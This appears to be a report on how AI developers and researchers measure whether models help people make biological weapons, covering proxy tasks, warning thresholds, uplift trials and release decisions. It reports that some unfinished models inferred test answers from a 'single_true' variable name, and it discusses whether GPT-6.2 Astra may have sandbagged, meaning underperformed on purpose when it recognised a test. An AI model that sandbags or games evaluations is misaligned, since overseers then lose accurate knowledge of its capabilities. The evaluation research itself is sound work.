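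SecureBio depends on developers for access to models before launch. OpenAI gave it GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October. SecureBio delivered preliminary findings four days later and its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. OpenAI switched off the automatic filters for some of the tests and suggested ways to get the model's best performance, while SecureBio kept control of the methods. Such testing is a real check on a company's own numbers, but a few weeks is a short time to find everything a model can do.

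### Four proxy tasks for designing a new agent

The upper threshold is harder to test for, because the obvious test would be to ask a model to design a dangerous new agent and then see whether the design works. OpenAI currently uses four proxy tasks instead, which are harmless but seem to need some of the same skill. In each, the model predicts the results of experiments that scientists have already done. Three use unpublished results from outside scientists, and the fourth comes from Dyno Therapeutics.

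| Proxy task | Measure | Warning score | Best score for Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict how well variants of a virus shell used to carry genes will assemble | Rank correlation | 0.60 | 0.528 |
| Predict how small changes affect a well-studied human protein | Share of variation explained | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Predict which animals' receptors certain coronaviruses can use | Composite score | 0.75 | 0.45 |
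| Predict which mutations will appear as bacterial viruses evolve | Prediction error (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

On the first task, a score of 1 means the model put all the variants in the right order, and 0 means its order was unrelated to the right one. A simple method based on a free protein model scores 0.288. Astra's score is about three-quarters of the way from there to the mark, and no better than GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 0.529.

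On the second task, a score of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means the model did no better than guessing the average every time. The score rose from 0.30 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.40. On the third task, the best score rose only from 0.43 to 0.45.

The fourth task uses the negative log-likelihood, which is high when a model gave little probability to the mutations that appeared. Astra scored 12.58, and the mark is 9.40. If OpenAI averages over mutations and uses natural logarithms, as is usual, Astra typically gave those mutations about one twenty-fourth of the probability needed to reach the mark, since e^3.18 is about 24.

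The table includes results from the helpful-only version wherever they were better. This version did slightly better on the third and fourth tasks but worse on the second, where it scored 0.35 compared with the ordinary model's 0.40. So removing refusals didn't uncover any large hidden ability. That makes sense, because the tasks are harmless enough that a model has little reason to refuse them.

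Predicting the effect of a small change to a well-known protein, with about half the measurements already supplied, is a much narrower problem than inventing something new. OpenAI reasons that a model that does poorly on the narrow problem probably can't do the broad one either. A score below the mark is therefore fairly good evidence that a model has not reached Critical by this route. A model that scored above it might still be unable to design a working agent, so a high score would be a reason to look further.

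The weak point in this reasoning is the assumption that an expert needs to predict these things well. If an expert could develop a dangerous agent without doing so, perhaps by trying many variants in a laboratory, a low score would prove little. OpenAI describes the benefit of such predictions as less trial and error, which suggests they would speed up a project that might also succeed without them, at greater cost.

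### How unsettled the marks are

For the lower threshold, OpenAI can compare a model with people who take the same test, but it has no such comparison for the proxy tasks. Nobody has observed, for example, how accurately a model would have to predict mutations in bacterial viruses before an expert could use it to develop a weapon. OpenAI admits that it is difficult to set warning scores for these tasks.

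OpenAI based the marks for the last three tasks on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, plus a statistical baseline for the mutation task. It based the mark for the virus shells on advice from experts inside and outside the company. OpenAI calls the marks preliminary and expects to change them and the methods as it learns more.

OpenAI has changed such warning scores before. Until September, it relied partly on two other proxy tasks: picking out the protein that binds to a target, and designing DNA that binds strongly to proteins that control genes. The two system cards give different warning scores for these tasks.

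| Retired test | Mark in the June 2026 card | Mark in the GPT-6 Astra card | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein binding | 50% | 30% | 3.13% | 0.0% |
| DNA design, as win rate over a free tool | 80% | 90% | 13.64% | 11.27% |

OpenAI made one mark stricter, lowering it by 20 points within about three months, and made the other more lenient by raising it 10 points. The scores were so low that either pair of marks would have led to the same conclusion, so there is no sign that the company changed the marks so that a model would pass.

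OpenAI's reasons for the marks also changed. In June, it justified 50% by pointing out that biological projects have many steps and that errors multiply. By September, it based 30% on a survey of 20 experts and its own specialists' judgement. By the June reasoning, a project with five steps would succeed 3.1% of the time if each step had a 50% chance of success, and 0.24% of the time if each had a 30% chance, which is about 13 times less often. Some of the change may reflect a different way of scoring, but neither card explains why the experts' view replaced the earlier argument.

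A similar revision would matter more for the current tasks, on which Astra is closer to the marks. The drop from 50% to 30% was a cut of two-fifths, and the same proportional cut would lower the marks for the first three tasks to 0.36, 0.36 and 0.45. Astra's best scores of 0.528 and 0.40 would then be above the first two, and its 0.45 would equal the third. Nothing suggests that OpenAI plans such a cut, but the finding "below the threshold on all four" depends on marks that are about as uncertain as the ones OpenAI has just dropped.

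An indicative threshold protects against wishful thinking only if the company sets it before seeing the score. OpenAI wrote that it was working to replace the old tests before it began testing Astra, but it gave no date for the new thresholds. Publishing thresholds before the model is ready would show that the company set them in advance, with very little risk, because an attacker would learn nothing from a number like 0.60.

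### Flaws that OpenAI found in its own tests

OpenAI reported the results of the two retired tests one last time, partly to explain what was wrong with them. In the protein test, the model saw five candidates, and OpenAI deliberately didn't tell it that exactly one was a true binder. But OpenAI found from the run records that some unfinished versions of its models had worked this out from a variable name in the test's software, which included the phrase "single_true".

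Given the hint that one of five candidates is right, a model can score 20% by picking at random, which is two-thirds of the way to a mark of 30%. The June results allowed four attempts per task ("pass@4", which normally means that one success is enough). Random picks would then succeed on 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, of tasks and beat the June mark of 50% without any knowledge of proteins. No released model came near either mark, so the flaw doesn't seem to have caused a false alarm. But Astra scored zero after GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%, which is strange for a stronger model and suggests that the test measured something besides biology.

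The DNA test had a different problem, since no laboratory checked the designs. Another computer model, BPNet, predicted how well each design would bind, and OpenAI compared those predictions with BPNet's predictions for designs from a free tool called Ledidi. A model could therefore raise its score by finding sequences that BPNet wrongly rates highly. OpenAI expected this to become harder to distinguish from real skill over time, and chose to put its effort into tests based on laboratory measurements. The current four tasks use such measurements, which is a clear improvement.

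For the lower threshold, the more common problem is saturation. A test is saturated when models score so close to the highest realistic result that the test no longer distinguishes between them. OpenAI suspects that the test of tacit knowledge is saturated and thinks TroubleshootingBench may be close, and it is considering retiring both. Astra's adjusted score of 90% on the first test makes the concern easy to understand. The reason is less clear for TroubleshootingBench, because Astra got fewer than half the answers right before the adjustment and 63% after it. Perhaps the highest realistic score is well below 100% because some of the questions Astra missed have disputed answers or leave out information that anyone would need.

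Saturation makes a test less useful for research, but the test can still serve as a warning. A model that scores far above the mark has triggered the warning, even if the test can't show how far above it is. The danger is that a company will retire the tests that models pass and keep those they fail. Its results would then look more reassuring with each new model, although nothing had become safer. Astra is now above the mark for High on three tests and below it on one. Without the two tests that OpenAI may retire, it would be above on one and below on one. OpenAI had not dropped them by the end of October, when the contents of its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) still included both.

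A model that recognises a test may underperform on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on the tests for High and slightly better on those for Critical, and worries that sandbagging may have made these scores too low. OpenAI had reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did.

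Testing a helpful-only version doesn't rule out sandbagging, since a model trained to answer every question could still deliberately answer badly. But there is little evidence of sandbagging in biology. SecureBio's virology scores were higher for GPT-6.2 Astra than for GPT-6 Astra, which would be surprising if the model were generally underperforming on purpose. Mowshowitz doubts that the model deserves a Critical rating, though without confidence, and says the worry comes more from sandbagging in general than from these scores. Still, a hidden ability would matter most in the tests for Critical, because hiding ability at the lower threshold makes little difference once a model is rated High.

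### Skills that have no warning score yet

The four proxy tasks do not test two parts of the Critical threshold. The first is whether a model can come up with a dangerous new idea, which OpenAI lists as an obstacle alongside design. The second is automated production, the other way to reach Critical.

OpenAI began to explore both in November. Besides the tests for High and Critical, it added a group of "additional informational assessments" to the GPT-6.2 card. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's descriptions of several new exploratory tests. In one, the research group Sequitur measured how much of a simulated laboratory project GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out by itself. The project lasted several weeks and used harmless organisms. The model had to plan the work, operate simulated instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, with no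 guidance once it had started.

This comes much closer to the wording of the threshold than a set of questions does. It also raises the problem of what equipment to assume. The simulation gave the model a well-resourced and advanced facility, so a success would show what the model could do in one of the best laboratories, which few attackers have. OpenAI has not yet set an indicative threshold for this test, so no result could count as a warning.

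Two more tests deal with scientific originality. Bio-Probe uses 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics, and the model must estimate how likely each experiment is to support a given hypothesis. In EUREKA-Bench, the model must invent new methods for prediction problems in computational biology, which are graded separately on how well they work and how new they are. The separate grades are sensible because a model can easily be original and wrong, or accurate by copying a standard method. With only 21 results, Bio-Probe could miss a fairly large improvement between two models, or show one that was due to luck.

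OpenAI again relied on expert judgement to test the model's ability to generate dangerous ideas. Turner reports that the company invited two leading specialists in pandemic science to work with a helpful-only version of GPT-6.2 Astra under strict security. They used short, open-ended prompts, as an attacker without specialised knowledge might at the start of a project. They concluded that the model "shows weakness" in generating such ideas and struggles to combine known concepts into new threats.

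The verdict resembles what experts told Anthropic about Claude Opus 4.6 in February. The verdict is two people's opinion rather than a measurement, and other specialists might have prompted the model better or been easier to impress. Outsiders can't check it because OpenAI is keeping the details secret, which is reasonable, since any promising idea would be dangerous to publish. But the specialists examined the ability that the threshold is about, while the proxy tasks give more exact scores for abilities that are only related to it.

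## Trials that measure what people can do with a model

A controlled trial, unlike a test of a model alone, includes people who have to use the model's answers. Researchers recruit people like those a threshold describes, randomly assign each person to work with a model or without one (the control group), give everyone the same task and compare the results. The gap between the groups is a direct estimate of uplift, at least for that task, those people and that model.

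Random assignment matters because volunteers differ in ambition, talent and experience. If they could choose their group, the ambitious ones might all pick the model, and the researchers would credit the model with results that were due to ambition. Assigning volunteers at random spreads these traits roughly evenly between the groups.

In a blinded trial, the people who grade the results don't know which participants had the model, so their expectations can't affect the marks. The participants always know, because a chatbot can't be replaced with a convincing placebo. Knowing may make those with the model work more confidently and those without it give up sooner.

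A small trial can give a misleading result by chance. Suppose 6% of people would succeed at a task with or without a model, and each group has 76 people. The groups' success rates would often differ by 4 percentage points and occasionally by 7 or 8. Researchers express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true effect in about 95 trials out of 100. If the range includes zero, the trial hasn't shown that the model helps, but a wide range can include a large effect as well as zero, so the trial hasn't shown that the model is useless.

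### Written plans

OpenAI and RAND, an American research organisation, published the first two well-known trials about a week apart in January 2024. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial of 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI gave some of each group internet access alone and the rest internet access plus GPT-4, and asked for written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant. OpenAI called the result "at most a mild uplift" and too small to be conclusive.

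Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, had teams write attack plans using either the internet alone or the internet and a model. Each of the 15 teams produced one plan, so the trial had only 15 results to compare. AI CERTs, a certification company, reports that teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average, on a nine-point scale, than teams without one. The p-value was 0.64, which means that a gap at least this large would appear 64% of the time if the models made no difference.

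Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought both organisations might have overstated their conclusions, because RAND had tested only planning and OpenAI only whether people could find key information. Neither had tested whether anybody could carry out a plan. That December, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of the research, still judged the evidence immature, though it found no sign of an immediate risk. The RAND and OpenAI results are now mainly of historical interest, because RAND used models from the summer of 2023 and OpenAI used GPT-4, which is several generations old.

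Anthropic reported a much larger effect in the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. The company gave contractors up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and outside experts graded the plans. People with only the internet scored 25% on average, and people who also had Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic's analysis suggested that a ratio of 5 would mean significant additional risk and a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable.

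However, the control group averaged 25%, so the ratio could not have exceeded 4 even if the model had written perfect plans for everyone. That is below the figure that Anthropic associated with significant risk. Each group also had only eight to ten people, and Anthropic put a margin of 13 points on both averages. If both were wrong by the full margin, the ratio could be as low as 1.3 (50 / 38) or as high as 6.3 (76 / 12). Errors that large in opposite directions are unlikely, but a trial this small can't distinguish a ratio of 2.5 from one of 2.8.

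The scores also show the share of available marks a plan earned, not its chance of success, so a plan can score well and still contain one mistake that ruins it. In an earlier Anthropic trial, even the best plan had errors that would have made it fail in practice. Anthropic later tested specialists. In a 2026 trial that included Claude Mythos Preview, PhD-level biologists averaged 0.64 with a model and 0.37 with the internet alone, but none of the plans was fully viable.

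The largest written trial covers all four kinds of CBRN weapon. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's test of an unreleased model with 527 non-experts. For biology, participants had to have taken at least one relevant college course without finishing a degree in the subject. One group planned with the model from the start, and another planned with only a search engine. A third planned without the model on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones involved the model.

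Amazon defined "material uplift" in advance. The model had to improve plans by at least a tenth of the scale on at least one measure, and the improvement had to be statistically significant after a correction for testing many measures at once. (Without the correction, testing twenty measures at the usual 5% level would produce about one false alarm on average.) The model had to meet this standard both for plans written from scratch and for revised plans, and it did so only for radiological weapons. Amazon then changed the model's training and its content filters, repeated the test, and reported that the model no longer exceeded the threshold.

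The trial found no material uplift for biology. This is better evidence than the RAND result, because each group had about 45 people and the model was recent. The model may still have helped, since Amazon's standard would not count great improvement in first drafts as material uplift if the model did little for revisions. The participants also had less training than a graduate in science or engineering, Anthropic's example of someone with a basic technical background, so the result is weak evidence about graduates.

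Amazon also asked its experts whether the model's instruction was as good as that of an experienced teacher with a PhD. In biology, 19% of the sampled work reached that level, above the 10% that Amazon had set as a warning. The model therefore gave some expert-level instruction without materially improving the participants' plans. Perhaps the participants could find equally good explanations online, or didn't know how to use the model's.

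### Computer-based biology

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems that people can do entirely at a computer. Some were multiple-choice questions and others required programming. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with access to models could use several at once, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 after its release.

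The headline figure, that novices with models were "4.16× more accurate", is an odds ratio. Odds compare the chance of being right with the chance of being wrong. Novices got about 5% of the problems right without a model, which is odds of 5 to 95, and a little over 17% right with models. Their odds rose about fourfold, but their accuracy rose about 3.4 times. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, repeats the figure as if it described accuracy. A gain of 12 percentage points is still large, and the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, 2.63 to 6.87, is well above 1.

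Only part of this trial was randomised. The 47 participants with science or engineering backgrounds, who did the programming tasks, were randomly assigned to groups. The other ten alternated between working with and without models, and chose which question to do next from a list. Only these ten answered the multiple-choice questions, so those results depend on ten people, however many questions each answered. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that readers can't infer the design of a study of AI assistance from the everyday label for such studies, and this trial is a good example of why that matters.

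Novices scored 5.1% without a model and 27.7% with one on the Virology Capabilities Test, which developers also give to models alone. Experts without AI scored 22.2%. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four question sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores, though the experts had at most half an hour per question.

The models alone often scored higher than the novices who used them. On one set of molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49% alone, while novices who could consult models scored 25%. The novices must sometimes have rejected a model's correct answer or failed to elicit one. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Deferring makes sense when a model is far more likely to be right than its user, but a novice has no reliable way to tell when it is.

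### In the laboratory

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory that tested whether practical skill could be measured. The researchers gave a common three-day task to ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five could use the internet, and the other five could use both the internet and OpenAI's o1. Three of the five with o1 finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it.

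Chance could easily explain this threefold difference. If the model made no difference and four of the ten people were going to finish anyway, at least three of the four would land in the model's group about 26% of the time. The researchers also helped participants who got stuck, which makes the comparison even less clear. Romero-Severson and colleagues claim only that the result is consistent with uplift. They also report that participants in early trials with a version of ChatGPT that used video and sound repeatedly got instructions to press a red button on equipment that had no red button.

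The main evidence comes from a much larger trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates and half from biological fields. Between June and August 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks in a fully equipped laboratory. They had safety training but no instructions for the tasks, so they had to work out what to do and which materials to use.

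Active Site assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know whose they were. Before the trial began, the researchers publicly registered their main measure, which was how many people completed all three "core" tasks. This kept them from choosing the most interesting result afterwards.

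Five people in the internet group did so (6.6%) and four in the model group (5.2%). Two more successes would have given the model group the higher rate. The ratio of the model group's success rate to the internet group's is 0.79, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

The trial is more informative about the absolute difference. By a standard approximation, the interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points in favour of the internet group to about 6 in favour of the model group. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports predictions of the result from 77 people, including biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. The median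 forecasts were 12% without models and 27% with them. That gain of 15 points is far outside the interval, but the forecast ratio of 2.25 is inside the interval for the ratio. Whether the trial refuted the forecasts therefore depends on whether uplift is measured as a difference or a ratio.

The virologists' forecasts, 30% without models and 40% with them, were furthest from the actual success rates. They seem to have badly overestimated beginners and expected relatively little from the models, since they forecast that models would raise the success rate by a factor of only 1.3.

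Other results from the trial favour the models slightly. The model group did better on four of the five tasks. On one core task, 69% succeeded with models and 55% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 80% and 63%, and the difference was significant. That result deserves some caution because the researchers compared several tasks and the people who keep attending are no longer a random selection. Participants with models also got further on average. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the model group than of the control group reached the step.

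Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the effect is positive. This is probably the best single estimate of how much the models of mid-2025 helped beginners in a laboratory. It suggests a modest benefit and makes a very large one unlikely, but the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance.

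The trial was too small because the tasks were too hard. Active Site had planned for success rates of 19% and 40%. At the internet group's actual success rate, a trial would need about 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. This suggests a problem with the advice that Romero-Severson and colleagues drew from their pilot, to choose tasks that almost nobody can finish without a model. Such tasks leave plenty of room for a model to help, but researchers learn very little if hardly anyone finishes with the model either.

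### Why written results look better

The trials used different tasks and different units, so the figures below give only a rough comparison.

| Trial | Work | Without a model | With a model | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Written plans | 25% of marks | 63% of marks | 38 points | 2.5 |
| Eight sets of biology problems, 2026 | Computer work | About 5% correct | About 17% correct | 12 points | 3.4 |
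| Los Alamos pilot, 2025 | Laboratory | 1 of 5 people | 3 of 5 people | 40 points | 3.0 |
| Active Site, 2026 | Laboratory | 6.6% of people | 5.2% of people | −1.4 points | 0.8 |

The large effects are in written and computer work rather than physical work, except in the Los Alamos pilot, which had ten participants. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* draws the same contrast. Amazon's written trial was another exception, as it found no material uplift in biology. Still, mid-2025 models helped novices much more with questions that have a correct answer than with physical work, and there are several likely reasons for this.

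A model can do written work by itself, so someone who copies its answer to a multiple-choice question gets the mark without understanding anything. In a lab, the person has to carry out the model's instructions by hand and then describe the result well enough for the model to use.

Much of what a model adds on written tasks is also just help finding the right information. On one of the eight sets in the study by Zhang and colleagues, every participant received the key scientific paper at the start. People with models scored 53% and people without them 58%, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suspect that handing out the paper removed most of the models' advantage, though mistakes in how they set up that task make the result less reliable.

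Graders can give a written plan credit for each good part, but a single bad step can make a laboratory project fail. In the Active Site trial, the internet group's success rates on the three core tasks were about 55%, 18% and 12%. If success on each task were independent of success on the others, only about 1.2% would have completed all three (0.55 × 0.18 × 0.12). The actual figure was more than five times as high. Part of the gap comes from the trial's design, since participants had to pass one of the tasks before they could attempt another. But the gap also suggests that a few capable people did well on every task. If so, a model could help the average participant get a little further without changing who finished.

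Many participants also didn't make full use of the models. Four in ten never uploaded a picture, although a picture is often the easiest way to show what has gone wrong. But more use didn't clearly lead to more success. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. People with models considered them less useful in the eighth week than in the second, while people without models became more convinced that they were missing out.

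### The dispute over tacit knowledge

The preference for YouTube fits an old argument that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which comes from practice. If that is right, even a model trained on everything ever written can't teach what nobody has written down, and the barrier for novices stays high. Zhang and colleagues, though worried by their own results, count the need for this kind of expertise among the most important historical obstacles to biological weapons. Romero-Severson and colleagues also start from the view that people untrained in biology usually lack skill more than knowledge.

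Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by RAND, argue instead that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge and create a false sense of security. Their main example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work to build a bomb. The case shows that a determined person can sometimes manage without the training that experts consider necessary, but not how often this happens, because failed attempts attract much less attention. Chemistry may also be a poor guide to biology.

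Part of the disagreement is about what "tacit knowledge" means. In *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* (2025), the earlier version of their argument, Brent and McKelvey describe it as skill that people can't easily put into words. But much laboratory know-how is easy to explain, even if nobody has written it down. An experienced technician may never have recorded why a certain step tends to fail, but could quickly explain it if asked. A model can supply this kind of knowledge once it has learned it from enough sources, but it can only tell people to practise physical skills such as keeping a steady hand.

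In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak complain that people use “tacit knowledge” to mean any know-how an experiment requires. They warn that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on attackers' lack of laboratory experience when some misuse would need only basic skills.

Both sides can find support in the Active Site trial. Few people completed the core tasks even with the best models of the time, as believers in tacit knowledge would predict. But more than half of the internet group succeeded at one core task, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult because people normally learn it from a mentor. Whatever tacit knowledge it needed, most of these beginners picked it up in eight weeks from websites, videos and their own mistakes.

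*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis published in November 2026, further weakens the case for tacit knowledge. The researchers went through the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models, focusing on another core task, in which people had to choose materials and a method before doing any practical work. The original records suggested that 56 people in the model group had chosen the right materials, yet only 12 completed the task, so about four in five appeared to have failed during the practical work.

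The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had requested several materials, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues counted only 29 people whose final choices could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, or 41%, compared with the 21% that the original records implied. The models had often given bad advice about which materials to use, a choice that required no manual skill.

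The 41% success rate may overstate how well everyone else would have done at the practical stage with good advice, because people who made the right choices despite bad advice were probably more careful than average. Even in this group, 17 of the 29 failed, and lack of skill could explain many of those failures. But the finding changes what one should expect from better models, because wrong advice can disappear with the next release, whereas hands-on skill may improve slowly as models improve. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

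Automation might eventually avoid the problem by letting machines do the physical work. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn a request in ordinary language into an experiment. The person making the request needs much less practical skill. But other people built the laboratory, kept it supplied and dealt with some of the equipment failures, so the experiments still depended on their skill. Turner points out that the AutoDNA work doesn't show that novices could do anything dangerous with such a system.

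The evidence so far indicates that a lack of practical skill is an obstacle and that scores on written tests overstate what a beginner can do. But the low success rates of 2025 don't measure the size of that obstacle, because the models caused some of the failures.

### Harmless tasks and old models

Like the tests of models alone, the laboratory trials use harmless stand-ins. The Active Site trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work, and participants didn't have to combine the tasks into one project. It was also harder in some ways, since participants could work only four hours a day, couldn't study at home or ask anyone for help, and had to stop after eight weeks. It is difficult to say which set of differences matters more for the success rates, and harder to say how they affect the ratio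 between the groups.

The forecasters who had predicted the trial's results thought it was only partly relevant to real danger. Parry and colleagues asked them for the chance of a large outbreak in 2028 caused by people, whether deliberately or by accident. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% once they knew the results. A hypothetical repeat in which 25% of people succeeded with models and 5% without would have raised their estimate only to 0.7%, presumably because an outbreak depends on much more than whether novices can do laboratory work.

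The published laboratory trials also cover only beginners, so they give no direct evidence about the upper thresholds, which concern experts and new weapons. Luca Righetti, a senior author on the Active Site study, explains in an article for METR (2026) why trials with experts are harder to run. Expert teams are hard to recruit, success is hard to define when nobody has done the work before, and research that could be misused needs closer supervision.

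Time is the hardest limit to overcome. Active Site's trial took four people more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running, and its results appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session. Developers usually release a model days or weeks after finishing it, so they can't wait for a trial of this kind. Money is less of a problem, as the trial cost $1.9 million, less than Righetti's estimate for one of the leading biology benchmarks. Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year, separately from any launch, to check whether developers are still interpreting the quicker tests of each new model correctly. This would work only for models that a company can restrict after release, which excludes those with downloadable weights.

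No repeat of the Active Site trial with 2026 models appears to have come out by early December 2026. After seeing the first results, the forecasters expected about 7% of novices with models to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in a 2030 repeat. They made those predictions before Rodriguez and colleagues showed how many of the original failures began with bad advice.

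## From test results to a decision

Developers mostly base their decisions on evidence they can gather quickly, such as exams, computing tasks and a few weeks of work by invited experts. This evidence is better at showing that a model is below a threshold than at showing that it is above one. A model that lacks a skill the weapons project needs probably can't make the project succeed, but the project could still fail for many other reasons even if the model has that skill.

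Some invented numbers show how lopsided the evidence can be. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 20% suspicion that a new model is over a threshold. A model that is over would pass a certain test 98% of the time. A model that is under would still pass 40% of the time, because the test covers only one of the skills that matter. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the model is over the threshold becomes

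after a fail: (0.20 × 0.02) / (0.20 × 0.02 + 0.80 × 0.60) ≈ 0.8%

after a pass: (0.20 × 0.98) / (0.20 × 0.98 + 0.80 × 0.40) ≈ 38%

A fail almost settles the question, while a pass leaves the model more likely under the threshold than over it.

In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI took Astra's low scores on the proxy tasks as grounds for not treating it as Critical. Astra scored high on most of the tests for High, but OpenAI did not take this as proof that the model could help a novice make a weapon. It concluded only that Astra should be "precautionarily treated as High", and added that laboratory studies with people might eventually change this.

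A low score is reassuring only if the test showed the most that the model can do. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's testing, questions whether one task did. Claude Mythos 5.1 had to model and design RNA sequences, and Anthropic compared it with people who spent two to three hours on the same problem. The model had a budget of a million tokens (the fragments of text that it reads and writes), which cost about $50, less than a well-funded attacker would spend. The reviewers estimate that the people had two to ten times the model's resources, but they can't be sure that this lowered its score.

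When a model scores high, developers look for other kinds of evidence. They use expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model and judge its answers. Sometimes they also run trials with volunteers or have outside groups test the model. Anthropic also tests versions of a model from different points in its training and considers the trend as well as the final result.

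This evidence can rarely be reduced to a single number. For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, experts rated the help they got on a scale from 0 to 4, where 3 is equivalent to consulting a knowledgeable specialist and 4 to consulting a world leader in the field. The biologists' median was 2. Two chemists gave the model 3 and a third gave it 0. The chemists' median is therefore 3 and their mean is 2, but it is more useful to ask why one of them got no help from the model, and answering that takes human judgement.

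### Who decides

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. Under the 2025 framework, the chief executive or someone they appoint then makes the decision. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final determination after staff write up the findings and colleagues comment, according to *The Claude Fable*, InstantWiki's automated summary of Anthropic's documents. Under the company's 2025 policy, the chief executive shared that decision. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, does not classify models. Since April 2026 Anthropic has had to brief it regularly, and the trust can request an outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers.

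Under Google's 2025 frameworks, if a model has reached a threshold, internal governance bodies decide whether its safety case is good enough for release. One version names the AGI Safety Council of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, as an example of such a body.

All three companies ask outsiders for evidence and opinions, but none of their policies lets an outsider overrule the company's classification.

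### When a company can't rule a threshold out

Precautionary classification means treating a model as over a threshold because testing couldn't show that it is under. The justification is that missing safeguards could contribute to a mass killing, while unnecessary ones annoy scientists and lose some business. With a 38% chance that the model is over the threshold, as in the example, few people would want to wait for proof before adding safeguards.

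Anthropic did this first, in May 2025. It released Claude Opus 4 with the protections designed for CBRN-3, its lower threshold at the time, although it had not decided that the model had reached that threshold. It did so because the model's knowledge of the subject had increased so much that Anthropic could no longer clearly rule the threshold out, as it had for every earlier model. Its small trial of written plans had been too imprecise to show whether the model had reached the threshold. *Anthropic's CB-2 gap shows biorisk*, from gentic.news, cites the decision as an early case of applying protections before a firm finding.

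OpenAI followed in July with ChatGPT agent. OpenAI wrote that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but had "chosen to take a precautionary approach".

In August 2025 Google reported its first early-warning alert for CBRN, for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a model that spends longer on hard problems. Google sets its alerts below the threshold to leave time to respond. It judged that the model had enough technical knowledge in some CBRN scenarios to set off the alert, and added protections while it investigated whether the model had reached the threshold. The practical effect was similar to that of the other two decisions, but Google's announcements are easier to interpret because it has a separate name for cases where it isn't sure whether a model has reached the threshold.

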